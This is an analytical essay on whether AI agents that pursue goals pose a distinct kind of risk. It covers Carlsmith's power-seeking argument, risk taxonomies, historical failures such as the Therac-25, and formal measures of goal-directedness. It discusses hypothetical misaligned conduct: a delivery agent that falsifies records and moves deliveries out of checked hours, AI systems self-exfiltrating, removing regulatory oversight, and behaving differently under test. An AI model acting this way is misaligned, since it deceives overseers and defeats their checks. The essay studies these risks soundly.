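# Tools and Agents with Goals: How the Risk from AI Changes When a System Pursues Ends of Its Own

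## The claim that a system with goals is a different kind of danger

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often distinguish tools, which people use, from agents, which pursue goals. Both can do harm, but many of these researchers hold that an agent is a different kind of danger because it can work against the people who try to contain it. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrated the point with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and to stop from spreading, but is not trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up.

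Carlsmith calls this kind of damage passive and counts plane crashes as another example. He worries about losing control of highly capable agents whose objectives conflict with those of the people around them, since such agents would try, in sophisticated ways, to defeat any attempt to stop them. He concedes that pathogens and computer viruses come closer to this than radioactive material does, because they are good at copying themselves, but they lack the agency and intelligence he has in mind. Whether a system pursues goals also doesn't determine how much harm it can do, since a reactor can ruin a whole region and a program with a goal may be too weak to hurt anyone.

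A looser version of the claim has reached the wider public. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI "is not just another tool. It is an agent", and compared it to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. Harari's version combines learning, changing and making decisions, whereas the argument depends on something narrower, the pursuit of goals. A spam filter learns from examples and decides which messages to block, but nobody thinks it has goals.

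### Tools, agents and goals

A tool gets its purpose from its user and does not choose actions to bring about an outcome of its own. When a van driver types an address into a route planner, for example, the program works out a sequence of roads, which the driver may follow or ignore. If the driver gives up halfway and goes home, the program does nothing to get the parcel delivered another way.

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome and changes them when circumstances change. Suppose a shop instructs a software agent to get a parcel to a customer by noon. The agent books a courier and tracks the van. If the van breaks down, the agent books another, and if nobody answers the door, it messages the customer to ask whether a neighbour could take the parcel.

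A goal is the outcome an agent steers towards, in this case getting a parcel to the customer by noon. An observer can recognise the goal because it stays the same even if the courier, the road and the hour all change. Saying that a machine "wants" something need only mean that it steers in this way, not that it has feelings or is conscious. How to measure the steering is a separate and difficult question.

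The difference lies in whether a system plans in order to promote objectives of its own. Carlsmith uses the term "agentic planning" for making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A system that produces a plan merely because it was asked to does not qualify, however good the plan. The difference does not depend on being able to move objects or spend money, since Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent. A route planner that chose its recommendations for their effect on where drivers ended up would belong with the delivery agent, even if it never drove a vehicle.

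### Three familiar routes to harm and a fourth

In 2019 the prevailing approach divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) kept both categories and added a third, structural risk. Misuse means that a person uses the technology for an unethical end, such as when bank robbers plan their getaway with a route planner. An accident means that the system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a route planner with an outdated map sends a lorry under a low bridge.

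Structural harm can occur even when nobody misuses anything and every device works as it should. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. According to one prominent but still debated interpretation, this helped cause the war. In a milder case, route planners give each of a thousand drivers the fastest route, and a village street fills with traffic. Changing one person's conduct could considerably reduce the risk from misuse or accidents, but it would leave structural risk roughly the same.

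Real events tend to mix these routes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the crash was an accident with a structural cause. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive braking system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

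Goals add another route to harm, in which a system competently pursues something that nobody intended. Suppose that the shop's developers train their delivery agent by rewarding it whenever the record shows a parcel as delivered. The agent might learn to get parcels recorded as delivered, whether or not they arrive. It would then press couriers to tick the box early, and if the staff began to telephone customers in the afternoon as a check, it might move the doubtful deliveries to the evening. Nobody has misused this agent, and nothing in it has broken, but it has a misaligned goal, which is an outcome that a system in fact pursues and that its makers or users did not intend.

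In the invented shop, the specification was flawed because the developers rewarded the wrong thing. A system can also learn a misaligned goal from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes learned programs for which this happened: they did well in training but competently pursued an undesired goal in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a simple example from a computer game. The agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, so the specification had no flaw. But in training, reaching the end of the level was closely correlated with getting the coin, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. The mistake was invisible until reaching the end no longer meant getting the coin. This small failure in a game shows only that the mechanism exists.

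Classifications of AI risk differ on whether misaligned goals are a separate category. The delivery agent that falsifies its records is an accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, which covers any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, likewise places "loss of control" under malfunctions, alongside fabricated facts and faulty code. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) instead sort risks by who or what is mainly responsible. They treat misalignment as a main category, alongside misuse and systemic risk, and accidents as a factor that makes the others worse.

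Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest reason for putting misalignment under a separate heading from mistakes. It groups risks by the measures that would reduce them. Its example of a mistake is an AI system that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line, burning it out, because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Testing and other standard safety engineering can greatly reduce such harm because no adversary is involved. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and the paper gives the driver of the risk as "The AI is an adversary". It reads "knowingly" very broadly, so that a bias instilled by training can count. Its second line of defence therefore draws on computer security, treating the system as an untrusted insider with limited access and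 constant monitoring. The paper adds that the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

### From predicting text to taking actions

Most of the agents in this debate run on language models, which developers train in stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a large web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength) predicts how passages from an immense quantity of text continue, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the connections whenever a prediction is wrong. Post-training refines the result with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The finished model still only turns text into more text. It can act because of ordinary software called an agent loop, which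 *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's programming agent Codex. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of available operations. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an operation, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests an operation, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer. The same loop would run the delivery agent, with couriers and text messages in place of files.

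The loop doesn't change the model, so the same model can draft a delivery schedule for a manager and later carry one out. According to AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, a single instruction can turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep coming up with actions that make a given goal more likely, and to execute them.

Such an agent can get goals from two sources. The user typically states a task in plain words, as when a shop types "get this parcel there by noon". Training may also have left the model with tendencies that nobody wrote down, as it did with the agent in the coin game, and the shop knows little about these.

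Agent loops also make the older routes to harm more dangerous. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that agents can use, agents amplify misuse, mistakes and structural harms, as well as misalignment, as they gain autonomy, pursue more complex goals and can take a wider range of actions. An agent that can transfer cryptocurrency can do immediate and irreversible financial damage by mistake. An incident that involves an agent therefore does not necessarily involve a misaligned goal.

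### The argument in five premises

The case for treating goal-pursuing systems separately comes down to five premises.

1. Harm from tools comes from their users, from faults in them, or from the circumstances in which people use them.
2. Some AI systems pursue goals, or will do so.
3. Many goals give a system reasons to gain power and to resist correction.
4. A hazard that pursues goals responds to the defences against it.
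5. If such a hazard is more capable than its defenders, their usual advantages shrink.

The conclusion is that AI systems with goals need a separate place in the risk picture, beside misuse, accident and structural harm.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for AI audits, gives "agentic AI" its own category on the grounds that agents create "risk profiles absent from passive prediction systems". Its examples include an agent with permission to delete files that reads too much into an instruction, and a network of agents with conflicting objectives whose joint behaviour none of them intended. The first looks like an accident and the second like structural harm. The category covers whatever can go wrong when software acts with little supervision, whereas the five premises concern a system that steers towards an outcome its makers did not choose.

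The premises are different kinds of claim, so different things could refute them. The claim that tools do harm only through users, faults and circumstances is conceptual, and follows more or less from the definition of a tool. If someone found a device that did harm by choosing its actions for the sake of an outcome, the right response would be to stop calling it a tool. The claim that some AI systems pursue goals is empirical. It depends on what developers build and what training produces, although we first have to settle what would count as pursuing a goal.

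The premise about power is partly conceptual and partly empirical. Carlsmith understands power as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives, and we can work out by reasoning alone that money, access and staying switched on are useful for many ends. We have to observe a particular trained system to learn whether it acts on such reasons. The premise also needs limits. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, state the argument as a claim that advanced systems are likely to seek power "under certain assumptions". Carlsmith restricts the premise to systems whose picture of the world is broad enough to include power over people. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans in pursuit of a goal by his definition, but its model of the world covers only the board.

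The claim that a goal-pursuing hazard responds to defences is mainly conceptual, because an agent changes its actions when its circumstances change, and a fence or an inspection is one of those circumstances. Whether a given system can detect the defence is an empirical question. There is some evidence that language models can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

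The last premise is an empirical claim about what would happen if a system outmatched those defending against it, so one can accept it while doubting that such a system will ever exist. The 2026 report, based on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. According to ASIS International's account of the report, opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly, and some experts call it implausible.

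The conclusion depends on some of the five premises more than others. If the premise about power were false, and AI agents pursued only the task in front of them, the delivery agent that learned to falsify its records would still shift its doubtful deliveries to the hours when nobody checks, and the shop would still need defences that allow for this. Power-seeking and superior capability mainly affect how bad the outcome could be. The case for a separate category could hold without them, but it does require that AI systems pursue goals.

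## What a tool is, and how tools that want nothing do harm

A tool is something that gets its purpose from its user, does not choose means to an end, and does nothing to stay in use. A carpenter can use a hammer to nail a shelf together or to prop a door open, whichever she wants. If a nail bends, the hammer does not try another way to drive it in, and if she puts the hammer in a drawer, it stays there.

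The second mark needs some care, because many tools compute. A route planner compares many roads and finds a new route when the driver misses a turn, but it is only running the search she requested again from her new position.

The third mark concerns the device, not the people around it. A hospital may keep using an outdated scanner for years because a new one costs too much, but the hospital makes that decision.

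### Neutral tools and biased ones

Many people conclude from the first mark that technology is morally neutral. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which "doesn't care whether you use it to build a house" or to crush somebody's skull. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) cites the remark and states the thesis precisely as the claim that, necessarily, technological artefacts do not embody moral values. The word "necessarily" makes this a bold claim, because one possible artefact that embodied a moral value would refute it.

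The political theorist Langdon Winner had attacked the idea of neutral tools long before, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980). He argued that people who ask only how a device is used overlook what its design has already settled. His best-known example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York, supposedly had them made too low for buses to keep poor and black people away from the beaches. The story is doubtful. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, pointed out that American parkways excluded buses and lorries almost everywhere, whatever the height of the bridges, and that other roads also led to the beaches.

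Winner's other examples are less famous but support his argument better. In the 1880s the owner of a Chicago factory that made harvesting machines spent about $500,000 on new foundry moulding machines that unskilled men could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. He had wanted to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union, and by then he had succeeded.

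The mechanical tomato harvester did far more damage, though nobody seems to have intended it, and Winner knew of nobody who thought it was a plot. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the crop grew. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

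The philosopher David Morrow has explained how a device can have such effects without malice in its users. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argues that technology changes what people do by changing what things cost. The harvester made tomatoes cheap to pick for the large growers who could afford it, so using it was a reasonable business decision for each of them. The price of tomatoes then fell, and small growers had to pick more by hand to earn the same income.

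The fullest defence of neutrality is Pitt's *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). As Miller reconstructs it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, the argument has two premises. The first is that if an artefact contains values in any interesting sense, an observer must be able to find them there, and the second is that no observer can. Pitt imagines someone unrolling the plans for one of Moses's overpasses and asks which of the numbers on them is the value.

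Miller replies that we can find the values by asking what a feature is for. If the high bars between a bench's seats have no reasonable purpose except to stop homeless people from lying down, then the bench embodies that aim. Heyndels adds that Pitt's way of looking would also miss that the object is a bridge, because being a bridge depends on what people made it to do, and an inventory of bricks and heights doesn't include that. I find no good answer to this in Pitt's argument, and the strong form of the neutrality thesis looks false.

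A biased artefact still has no goal. If the small growers had formed a cooperative and bought a harvester, it would have picked their tomatoes just as well and done nothing to drive them out of business. If a homeless man lays a board across the bars of the bench and sleeps on it, the bench does nothing to stop him. The city council, which wants to keep people from sleeping there, may order higher bars.

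Winner's strongest claim is that the atom bomb is so deadly that any government that adopts it needs a rigid chain of command, and therefore some authoritarian organisation. If he is right, the bomb greatly constrains its owners, but it still does not choose anything to keep them obedient.

### Cases between tools and agents

Many things, some of them very old, lack one or more of the marks. The table lists eight cases with a verdict on each.

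| Case | Purpose comes from a user | Selects no means to an end | Does nothing to stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Holds, though the user may be long gone | Holds | Holds for most mines |
| Thermostat | Holds | Holds, barely | Holds |
| Homing missile | Holds | Fails in part | Holds |
| Chess program | Holds | Fails on the board | Holds |
| Computer worm | Holds at its release | Holds for most worms | Fails |
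| Bacteria evolving drug resistance | Fails | Holds | Fails in effect |
| Domesticated animal | Fails in part | Fails | Fails |
| Corporation | Fails in part | Fails | Fails |

A landmine can kill a farmer decades after the war has ended. Some mines also have a fixed trigger that sets them off when someone lifts them. This looks like resistance to removal, but the trigger responds only to lifting, so it doesn't stop a clearance team from blowing up the mine from a distance.

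A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees while the weather changes, so it has a target of a sort, but only one way of reaching it. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending it the same signal. A homing missile continually corrects its course as an aircraft turns, which is closer to choosing between methods. But its steering rule is usually fixed, and a pilot can exploit this by dropping a flare that draws a heat-seeking missile away.

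A chess program compares courses of action by where they lead, and it finds a new plan when its opponent blocks the old one. Like AlphaGo, it pursues a goal, but only on the board. No move there affects whether its owner switches it off, so outside the game it behaves as a tool. Formal tests of agency address how much of this selection a system must do before it counts as having a goal.

Computer worms lack the third mark. In 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It first checked whether each computer was already running a copy. Morris expected administrators to block the worm by faking a positive result, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven when the result was positive. Copies piled up, and machines across the early internet became too slow to use. The worm could get past this defence only because Morris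 had planned for it.

Drug resistance is harder to classify, because bacteria defeat defences that nobody had thought of when the bacteria first appeared. After doctors began to use penicillin widely, resistant strains spread, which made an enzyme that breaks the drug down. Chemists altered the molecule so that the enzyme no longer worked on it, and within a couple of years British hospitals were finding bacteria that survived the new drug, methicillin. Resistant infections now kill more than a million people a year. Someone who saw only this sequence of events might well think that an opponent was responding to the chemists.

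Bacteria become resistant to drugs without ever comparing two courses of action. They make errors when they copy their genes, and a few of these errors happen to protect against a drug. When a patient takes the drug, the unprotected bacteria die and the protected ones multiply. Bacteria can also pass protective genes to one another, sometimes between species.

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück demonstrated the role of chance in resistance in 1943, using a bacteria-killing virus instead of a drug. They grew many separate cultures, then exposed them all to the virus. If contact with the virus had caused the resistance, each culture should have had roughly the same number of survivors, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance arose by chance during growth, most cultures should have had few survivors and an occasional one a huge number, because a mutant that appeared early would have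 left many descendants. They found the uneven pattern, which showed that the mutations had arisen before the bacteria met the virus and independently of it.

This blindness gives doctors an advantage they would not have against a planner. Suppose that one bacterium in a million resists drug A and one in a hundred million resists drug B, and that the two mutations are independent. An infection of a billion bacteria then contains about a thousand that survive A and about ten that survive B. The chance that a given bacterium survives both is one in a hundred trillion, so the whole infection probably contains none. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. If they gave the drugs one after the other, the survivors of A would multiply, and some of their many descendants would resist B as well. Evolution gets through a series of defences when each step is useful by itself,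 whereas a planner who knew about several defences could prepare for all of them at once.

A hazard can therefore adapt to defences without having a goal, as bacteria do. Even if every hazard with a goal responds to defences, we cannot infer a goal from the response alone.

Animals and corporations are exceptions to the idea that people merely used their earlier technologies. A farmer decides what a plough horse is for, but the horse also wants food and rest, and it can find its own ways to get them, such as breaking a fence. A corporation gets its purposes from founders, shareholders and managers, but it may lobby against a law that would close it down. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, denies that AI systems have intentions but accepts that the organisations deploying them have interests. However, farmers have always been cleverer than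 their horses, and a corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order or testify in court.

So the claim is true of almost all manufactured objects, but not of animals or organisations. A manufactured object that chose its own means in the wider world and worked to stay in use would still be new.

### Two disasters without an opponent

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Clinics in the United States and Canada had eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

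In March 1986 a man came to a clinic in Tyler, Texas, for a dose of 180 rads to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. When she started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen also showed a dose far below the one prescribed, so she pressed the key to proceed. Simulations later suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

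Engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. One of them reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

Fritz Hager, the clinic's physicist, then took the machine out of service and went through the treatment with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the malfunction appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. Hager practised until he could reproduce it at will. The manufacturer's engineer could reproduce it only after Hager told him to type faster.

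This happened because two parts of the program used the operator's entry at different times. One part set the beam, and it could miss a correction she made during the eight seconds or so when the magnets were adjusting. Another part used the corrected entry to position the equipment in the beam's path. The software apparently never checked that the two settings matched. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors, and it gave no justification for its estimate that the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode was four in a billion.

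The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but the error had never hurt anyone. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on the machine, and a physicist there eventually traced the blown fuses to the bug. The Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off, whereas the designers of the Therac-25 had relied largely on software. The manufacturer recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner consider adding such safeguards more important than fixing any single bug, since almost all complex software will eventually do something unexpected.

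For a few weeks the Therac-25 had seemed to work normally whenever engineers tested it, but only because they typed too slowly to trigger the fault. Once Hager had found the right keys and typing speed, he could reproduce the failure every time and measure the dose.

Every program involved in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 may have worked as its owners intended. American regulators found from trading records that an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate equal to nine per cent of the recent trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about nine per cent, below the previous day's close.

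An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares. Prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, so misuse probably played a part too. But the selling program followed a rule about as simple as a thermostat's, and it did nothing to get around the pause.

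### Catastrophe without a goal

Harm of this kind could become much larger even if no machine acquires a goal. A ruler who wants to seize a country needs soldiers, clerks and informers, and some of them may refuse. The Chicago factory owner had a similar problem with his skilled workers, and he solved it with machines that unskilled men could run. A highly capable AI system that did whatever it was told could provide the skill and labour the ruler needs, guided by his ambition and judgement. Such a system might also arrive sooner than one that plans for itself, because it has to do less.

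A single ordinary fault might also affect many banks, hospitals and power companies at once if they all came to depend on the same few AI systems. The trading pause of 2010 worked because one exchange could briefly stop one market, but nobody could stop a country's hospitals in the same way.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that obedience is a greater danger than rebellion. On its reading, HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills members of its crew because it follows its mission too faithfully. The commentary finds the same pattern in the 2010 crash and in YouTube's recommendation system, which promoted controversy and misinformation because it was maximising engagement. It compares such systems to a genie who grants wishes literally rather than as they were meant.

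The comparison conflates two kinds of obedience. The selling program of 2010 applied a rule and stopped when the market stopped. In another of the commentary's examples, an AI system told to maximise a company's profits decides to eliminate regulatory oversight. That system selects means to an end and removes an obstacle, so it is an agent with a misaligned goal, even though it is carrying out an order. The commentary notes that such a system might learn to avoid triggering financial safeguards, "unlike the mindless algorithms that caused the Flash Crash". Much of its argument that obedience is dangerous is therefore about agents that take their instructions literally.

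A ruler with an obedient AI system is a serious danger, but so are agents with goals of their own. If the ruler dies or changes his mind, a tool does not carry on with his coup. His opponents have to outwit a human being, who can supervise only so much. An AI agent with its own goals could be misused in all the same ways, and it could also cause harm that no user wanted. Someone who expects obedient systems to become dangerous first has a good reason to work on misuse first, but not to treat the danger from agents as less serious.

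### The case for calling AI a tool

Some scholars think it is a mistake to call AI an agent at all. In *AI is not an agent*, a reply to Harari's claim that AI is one, Margaryan (2025) argues that an agent must have forethought and intentions and be able to regulate and reflect on its own conduct, and that machines currently lack these abilities. She also thinks the choice of words matters, because people who think of AI as a rival or a colleague will design and regulate it differently from people who think of it as an instrument that should stay under human control.

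Rehak similarly argues that developers and users set an AI system's purposes from outside and modify the system when it fails to serve those purposes, as they would any other tool. In engineering, he says, calling a machine "autonomous" originally meant only that it had some flexibility in its means. He attributes the trading crashes to complex randomness or error. His main worry is about responsibility, because a company that says its AI "decided" something draws attention away from the people who bought and deployed the system.

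As a description, this depends on a demanding idea of agency. The shop's delivery agent may have no capacity for reflection, but it selects means to an end. The second mark excludes the flexibility of means that Rehak allows. Purposes also don't always come from outside in the way he describes, as the coin game showed. Rehak could call the outcome of that training a design error, and in a sense it was, but nobody had given the agent the goal it pursued.

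The point about responsibility is sound whether or not an AI system is called a tool. The owner of a dog that bites a child may have to pay damages even if the dog wanted to bite. In the same way, a company can be fully responsible for an AI system that pursues goals. But the company would also have to guard against the system, and it might not see the need if it thought of the system only as a tool.

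## What it means for a machine to want something

For a machine, wanting an outcome means steering towards it. Since the 1940s, engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whether a machine does this, and the tests give different results even for familiar machines. Three examples show how the tests differ: a thermostat, a chess engine, and a language model in an agent loop whose user has told it to get a parcel to a customer by noon.

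### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that was central to founding cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. That essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), set out to show that purpose is an important scientific concept. In the method described in its abstract, an observer examines an object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings) and how this relates to its input (any outside event that modifies the object). The method ignores what goes on inside the object.

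On this account, a machine has a purpose if it uses information about its results to correct what it does next. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of the field, stresses that information travels around this loop and that the energy involved does not matter. The same description can therefore fit both an animal and a machine.

A thermostat is the standard example of feedback. It reads the temperature and switches the boiler, the boiler warms the room, and the thermostat reads the temperature again. A chess engine also gets feedback, because the opponent's reply gives it a new position to work from. But it does most of its computation between moves, when it compares lines of play that nobody has played, and that comparison isn't feedback. A language model that answers a single question gets no feedback. An agent loop provides feedback by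 returning the result of each operation to the model, so if a courier's website reports an error, the model can adjust its next request.

This standard is weak because all three machines have a purpose by it. It does not distinguish a thermostat, which has one fixed response, from a system that tries another method when the first one fails, and that difference matters to anyone who wants to stop the machine.

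### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), his view is that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

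Saying that a thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees barely helps us predict what it will do. We can predict that the boiler will come on at nineteen just as well by knowing that the switch closes below twenty. No human could predict a chess engine's moves by working through millions of computing steps, but anyone who knows the game and assumes that the engine is trying to win can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen. The delivery agent falls somewhere between the two. From its goal, we can predict that it will look for a second courier if the first one cancels, but the prediction fails whenever the model loses track of the task.

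On this view, goals come in degrees, which seems right, but they also depend on who is predicting. An observer with unlimited time could predict the chess engine's moves by following its program step by step, without ever mentioning winning. It is also hard to identify goals only from what a system actually does, because some things serve an outcome perfectly by accident.

### Would it act differently in a different world?

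*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as much as any object could, but it would not change if someone widened the pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper therefore defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule that connects what it observes with what it does) if its actions had different effects on the world.

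Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 percent. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, and if it chooses left, with a probability of 30 percent. If the experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 percent of the time, and the mouse learns this over many trials, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. If the experimenter also changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side, it will choose right again. A mouse that only has a habit of choosing right would have been just as successful at the start, but it would keep choosing right after both changes.

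A thermostat fails this test. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its designers pass when taken together, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different device. Kenton and colleagues conclude something similar about systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy generally does not adapt, because its connections no longer change after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

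Whether a chess engine can be said to want to win depends on how it works. If the rules changed so that the player who suffers checkmate wins, an engine that searches ahead from a written list of rules would play very differently as soon as someone edited the list. A neural network that picks its moves without searching would keep playing for the old kind of win until someone retrained it.

The connections of a finished language model do not change during a task either, but the model can read. If the agent reads in the loop that a courier has stopped delivering on Saturdays, it can choose another courier without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them in ordinary language how the consequences of their actions have changed. An experimenter can do the same with a language model, so the delivery agent may pass where most frozen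 policies fail. A particular model might ignore what it reads, so experiments are needed to find out whether it passes.

### A measure of goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues instead turned Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better the best-fitting goal-pursuing policy predicts a system's choices than uniform guessing does.

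To calculate it, an investigator first writes down a suspected goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. The next step is to model how something pursuing that goal would behave. Since a system can pursue a goal well or badly, the method considers every level of success that is possible. For each level it takes the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as it can be, so that the model assumes nothing except the goal. The investigator then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the real system, and compares it with guessing:

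MEG_U(π) = max_p E_π [ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and p is one of the goal-pursuing policies. p(d | s) is the probability that p assigns to choice d in situation s, and n is the number of options. The formula adds up the difference over all the choices the system makes, and E_π averages the total over the system's actual behavior.

In the simplest case, a system chooses once between two options, one of which serves the goal. If it takes that option 90 percent of the time, the best-fitting policy does too. The average log-probability of that policy's predictions is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.33, while uniform guessing gets log 0.5, or about −0.69. The system's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A system that always takes the goal-serving option scores 0.69, the maximum for two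 options, and one that takes it half the time scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues work through the 80 percent case, which scores 0.19.

The score measures evidence that the system is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. Over twenty separate choices, the 90 percent system would typically provide about 7.4 nats of evidence, making its record roughly 1,600 times as probable under the goal-pursuing policy as under random choice. Doubling all the utilities does not change the score. A system that cannot influence an outcome scores zero for it, however often that outcome occurs.

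In a small simulated world with a cliff and a gusty wind, the score fell towards zero as the researchers made a walker's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the walker still moved optimally. Many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weak evidence that the walker was trying to succeed.

Measured against room temperature, a good thermostat scores the full 0.69 nats for every decision to switch the boiler on or off. This is odd for a device that fails the causal test, but the measure depends only on how the device behaves in its usual surroundings. A chess engine with thirty legal moves could score up to 3.4 nats for a single move, because there are many more ways to go wrong. Its score would be hard to calculate in practice, because that would require working out how players of every possible strength would choose. MacDermott and colleagues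 warn that the method may be unworkable for large problems.

With a language model, the investigator has to choose the outcome carefully. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for "wanting" to do what it does, so measuring a model against its own text would tell us little. The arrival of parcels would be a better choice. The measurement should also include the user's instruction, since an agent that follows instructions steers towards different outcomes as its instructions change. A low score doesn't prove that the model has no goal, because the investigator may not have thought of the right outcome.

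A system can also score high for a goal it does not have. The agent in the coin game described earlier would have scored well for collecting coins throughout its training, because reaching the end of the level nearly always meant getting the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that causal experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

Even then, behaviour alone may not settle what a system wants. Mindermann and Armstrong proved that if we don't know how rational a system is, its policy can be split into a goal and a method of planning in more than one way, and that watching it in more environments does not help. Winning chess moves could come from a good planner that wants to win, or from one that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that goal. MEG gives both the same score, just as it gives 0.37 both to a mouse that reaches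 the cheese 90 percent of the time and to one that avoids it 90 percent of the time. We can dismiss the second explanation for a chess engine because we know how people build them, but it is much harder to know what training has built inside a neural network.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

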